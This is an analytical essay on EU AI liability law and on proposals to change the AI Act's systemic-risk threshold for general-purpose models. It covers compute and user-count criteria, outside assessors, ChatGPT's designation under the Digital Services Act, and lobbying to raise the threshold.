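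The updated Product Liability Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own, so a person who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm can't claim under it. Wachter argues that the directive leaves out many of the harms most typical of AI.

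Some of these victims can use other laws. The EU's data protection law provides compensation for privacy breaches, including for the distress they cause. Its discrimination laws shift the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination. Wachter considers such laws insufficient. She has a good point about hidden harms, since people who never see a job advertisement because an algorithm excluded them won't know they have anything to complain about.

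She also objects that victims must prove both that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, but a layperson may not understand it. She therefore denies that the directive creates strict liability. Lawyers usually use that term for liability without fault, which the directive does impose. Her concern is that a defect in an AI system can be as hard to prove as fault. In *The European AI liability directives* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, similarly calls the contrast between a fault-based directive and a "supposedly strict" one fictional.

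Wachter leaves out some of the help that claimants get. Under Article 10(4) of the directive, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Courts can also order companies to present their evidence in an understandable form. A breach of the AI Act might also help claimants, because courts can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* suggests that a model provider could face this presumption if it fails to disclose its model's limitations, but says that how the directive applies to models is unsettled.

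Claimants still need money, time and probably an expert witness. Few people went to court under the old directive. Wachter cites a Commission estimate of 209 to 452 cases a year across the EU.

Wachter thought the AI Liability Directive would help even less. Claimants would have had to prove fault and damage, with only limited help in linking the two. The right to obtain evidence applied only to high-risk systems, and the directive excluded decisions in which a person had played a part, so a company might have escaped liability by adding a token human reviewer. The draft also covered violations of fundamental rights, but she expected this to matter mainly for AI in the public sector.

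The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the proposal would have produced different rules in different member states. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* warns that without credible EU liability rules, national rules may differ anyway and many victims may have weak redress. If Wachter was right about the draft, victims lost little immediate protection when it was withdrawn. But Parliament could have strengthened it, and it might have been extended to discrimination by private companies.

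Wachter proposed no-fault liability with a lighter burden of proof or, failing that, a full reversal of the burden. She also wanted the law to cover immaterial harm. Hacker (2022) complicates this proposal by pointing out that some systems, such as credit scoring, harm people even when they work properly, because their purpose is to rank people and reject some of them. He suggests that these systems face only presumptions of defect and causation, which the company can rebut. Without such a limit, a lender might have to compensate everyone it correctly turned down. No-fault liability is easier to defend for discrimination, where the law already defines the wrong.

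She also argued that companies may treat damages as a cost of doing business, and that bans, recalls and compulsory redesign would do more to prevent harm to society. The Commission has been able to order recalls of general-purpose models since August 2026, under the AI Act rather than any liability law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the updated Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies only to products that companies put on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will continue to govern older ones.

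## Changing the threshold: Wachter's proposals and their fate

Wachter spends about a page of her essay on changing the designation rules. She wants the EU to lower the compute threshold to cover smaller models that pose similar systemic risks. She also wants it to add other criteria, "such as a concrete number of end users", and to let outside assessors identify systemic risk regardless of a model's compute or number of users. She doesn't specify the new threshold, the number of users or who the assessors would be.

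By early December 2026, the EU had made none of these changes to its rules for AI models. It had put ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act because of its user numbers, but most political pressure on the compute threshold was to raise it.

### A lower threshold

The table shows whether a few models would meet the present threshold, one ten times lower and one ten times higher. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates or come from the usual formula based on parameters and training tokens.

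| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^24 | Above 10^25 (current) | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

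The best argument for a threshold of 10^24 operations is that it would cover DeepSeek-V3, which performed as well on common benchmarks as models trained with much more compute. It would also cover some distilled models. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier distillation example would count as using about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, but a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would fall just below the threshold.

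But lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations would also add Falcon 180B, a 2023 model far behind today's best, and would still miss some of the models whose exclusion Wachter criticises. Stable Diffusion 3 used less than a tenth of that amount, and Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, would have needed about 14 trillion training tokens to reach it. To cover every model that invents facts or repeats stereotypes, the threshold would have to fall to around 10^23, the Commission's rough cutoff for a general-purpose model, which would leave hardly any difference between the two tiers.

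A lower threshold would also affect much smaller companies. DeepSeek priced its training run at $2 per chip-hour. At that price and with DeepSeek's efficiency, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million and one of 10^24 about $1.7 million, not counting staff, research or failed runs. Many start-ups could afford the smaller run, which would then subject them to all the upper tier's duties.

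Many of these providers could reasonably argue that their models are far less advanced than the leading ones. The AI Office, with its 36-person evaluation unit, would have to consider each argument. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but this is subject to the normal budget procedure.

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using the compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They doubt that it can track a fixed level of capability, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach any given level. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, so the study's recommendation implies raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues disagree with Wachter mainly about the threshold's purpose, since they want to identify the models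 at the frontier and she wants to cover harms that most models share.

A less burdensome option would be to require providers to notify the Commission at 10^24 without presuming that their models pose systemic risk. The Commission would then know which efficient models to test, and most small providers would have to do little beyond filling in a form. But Article 52 ties notification to the condition for high-impact capabilities, so this would probably require an amendment to the Act.

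### Counting users

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Wachter argues that adding a user threshold to the AI Act would bring its concept of systemic risk closer to the DSA's.

The AI Act already has one such figure. Annex XIII presumes that a model available to 10,000 registered business users has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". Wachter writes in a footnote that the annex assumes systemic risk at this point, but the Commission must still weigh the model's reach against the other criteria and decide whether to designate it. The annex also lists the number of registered end users as a factor, but sets no figure for it.

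In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) make a fuller case for counting users. Their study, also written for the Joint Research Centre, does not represent the Commission's position. They argue that a chatbot influences what information its users read and how that information is framed. The effect on one person may be trivial, but across millions of people it could shift public opinion or reinforce prejudice. Their examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that relies on gender stereotypes when writing stories, and one that misleads people about climate change.

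None of this requires an advanced model. Röttger and colleagues think these risks are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but "almost certainly materialising right now". This helps Wachter's case considerably because it explains how an ordinary fault in a small model could become a risk to society.

The legal basis is weaker. Röttger and colleagues rely partly on Recital 111, which treats a large market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but a recital can't override the narrower definition in Article 3(65). If the Commission designated a model only because of its audience size, the provider would have a good argument against the designation in court.

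Designation might also do little to reduce the risks that prompted it, because the Code of Practice lets a provider conclude that bias is not a systemic risk of its model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes two further difficulties from the study, that more providers might face regulation and that regulators would need new expertise in monitoring bias and misinformation.

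### ChatGPT as a test case

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which put it in the DSA's strictest tier. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security and users' mental health.

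OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). That is 3.5 times the DSA threshold and equal to more than a third of the EU's population.

The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" for this reason. It is not yet clear how far the new duties reach beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

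The designation also subjects the best-known chatbot in Europe to audits and researcher access under the DSA. This provides much of the outside scrutiny Wachter wanted, although it applies to the service and not directly to the underlying models.

The same test would be hard to apply in the AI Act, because the Act classifies models rather than the systems people use. If ChatGPT divided its 159.1 million search users evenly among four models, and nobody used more than one, each model would have about 39.8 million users, below the threshold of 45 million. In practice, many people would use several models, so the result would depend on how OpenAI directed their questions and counted users.

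Companies that sell access to their models know their business customers but often not their customers' users. If ten apps with five million users each run on the same model, the model might have 50 million users, or far fewer if the same people use several of the apps. Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who interact directly with a model, both through the provider's own interface and through other companies' software. Providers above a certain size would report monthly figures to the regulator.

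Models whose weights anyone can download remain a problem, because people run them on their own computers or through hosting companies and nobody counts all the users. Download figures don't help much, since one copy could serve millions of people or go unused. This is a serious gap in Wachter's proposal because DeepSeek-V3, the clearest example of a capable model below the compute threshold, has downloadable weights.

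A user test would add little for ChatGPT's most advanced models, which are almost certainly above the compute threshold. It would matter more for the smaller models that companies offer for free. In 2024 that meant GPT-3.5, one of the models whose exclusion Wachter criticises. The test would also have to supplement the compute threshold rather than replace it, since a model has no users until its provider releases it.

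### Outside assessors

Wachter makes her third proposal in a single sentence, suggesting that external assessments could help determine whether a general-purpose AI "system" poses systemic risks. The Act's systemic-risk tier covers only models, so if she means systems literally, the EU would have to create a new category.

The Act already provides possible assessors for models, namely the scientific panel and independent experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92. But the Commission can use Article 92 to investigate systemic risks only in models that are already in the tier. It can evaluate other models only to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, and only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It might get around this limit by investigating whether a provider failed to notify it of a highly capable model, but it has no general power to have a model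 assessed just to find out whether it should be in the tier.

The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise AI systems that run on their provider's own model or belong to a very large platform or search engine. This covers products like ChatGPT but excludes some others, such as medical devices. The experts can help the Office check that a system complies with the Act, but they can't classify it as a systemic risk.

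The timing of an assessment matters most for models with downloadable weights, because a regulator can't recall every copy after release. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but how early it could step in is uncertain because the Act exempts research and testing. Assessors who wait until after release can see how people use the model, but it may already have caused harm by then.

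Assessors can't examine every new model in depth, so if they ignore compute and user numbers, they need another way to choose which models to assess. Public benchmark scores would be an easy way to do this. Wachter's proposal would work best for models like DeepSeek-V3, which score close to the leading models despite falling below the compute threshold.

### The power to change the rules

Wachter cites Article 52(4) as the Commission's power to change the threshold, but the correct provision is Article 51(3), as Erben, Negele and colleagues also say. Article 52(4) covers the designation of individual models and lets the Commission update the criteria in Annex XIII. The mistake doesn't undermine her main point, because the Commission can use either power without proposing a new law.

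In both cases the Commission would adopt a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission holds these powers until August 2029, and they renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

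Article 51(3) limits the reasons for a change. The Commission must amend the threshold when this is necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Wachter's argument that small models are catching up with large ones fits this well, but her argument that small models cause the same harms has nothing to do with technical progress. If the Commission lowered the threshold for that second reason alone, it would risk exceeding its powers.

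Adding a threshold for end users to Annex XIII would be easier. The Commission could probably set a number above which it presumes a high market impact, as the annex already does for business users, but it would still have to decide on each model individually. Automatically placing every model with 45 million users in the upper tier would need new legislation, as would compulsory outside assessment.

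### The campaign to raise the threshold

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Both governments had also opposed the rules on general-purpose models in 2023. If the threshold rose to 10^26 floating-point operations, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 would fall below it by current estimates. These models would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk, but their providers would still have to meet the duties for systemic-risk models if the models' measured capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

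Some experts also supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. They included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who helped lead the work on the code's safety chapter. The Act already has a rebuttal procedure, so presumably they wanted a more usable one. The think tank CERRE (2025) objected to relying on any single number. Like Wachter, it considers computation too narrow a test, but its concerns are technological neutrality and European competitiveness.

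The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. In an internal note in February 2026, it listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

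The Digital Omnibus could have settled the question of the threshold in July, but the Commission had preferred to keep it out of its wider simplification of digital law. The final text did not change Article 51 or Annex XIII. The AI Office began enforcing the rules with the old threshold and sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

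The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then. An act adopted in December 2026 would normally not take effect before March 2027. The Commission also appears not to have designated any model below the threshold, so nobody yet knows how it would weigh the Annex XIII criteria in practice. If it raises the threshold before it clarifies those criteria, more models will depend on a procedure that it has never publicly used.
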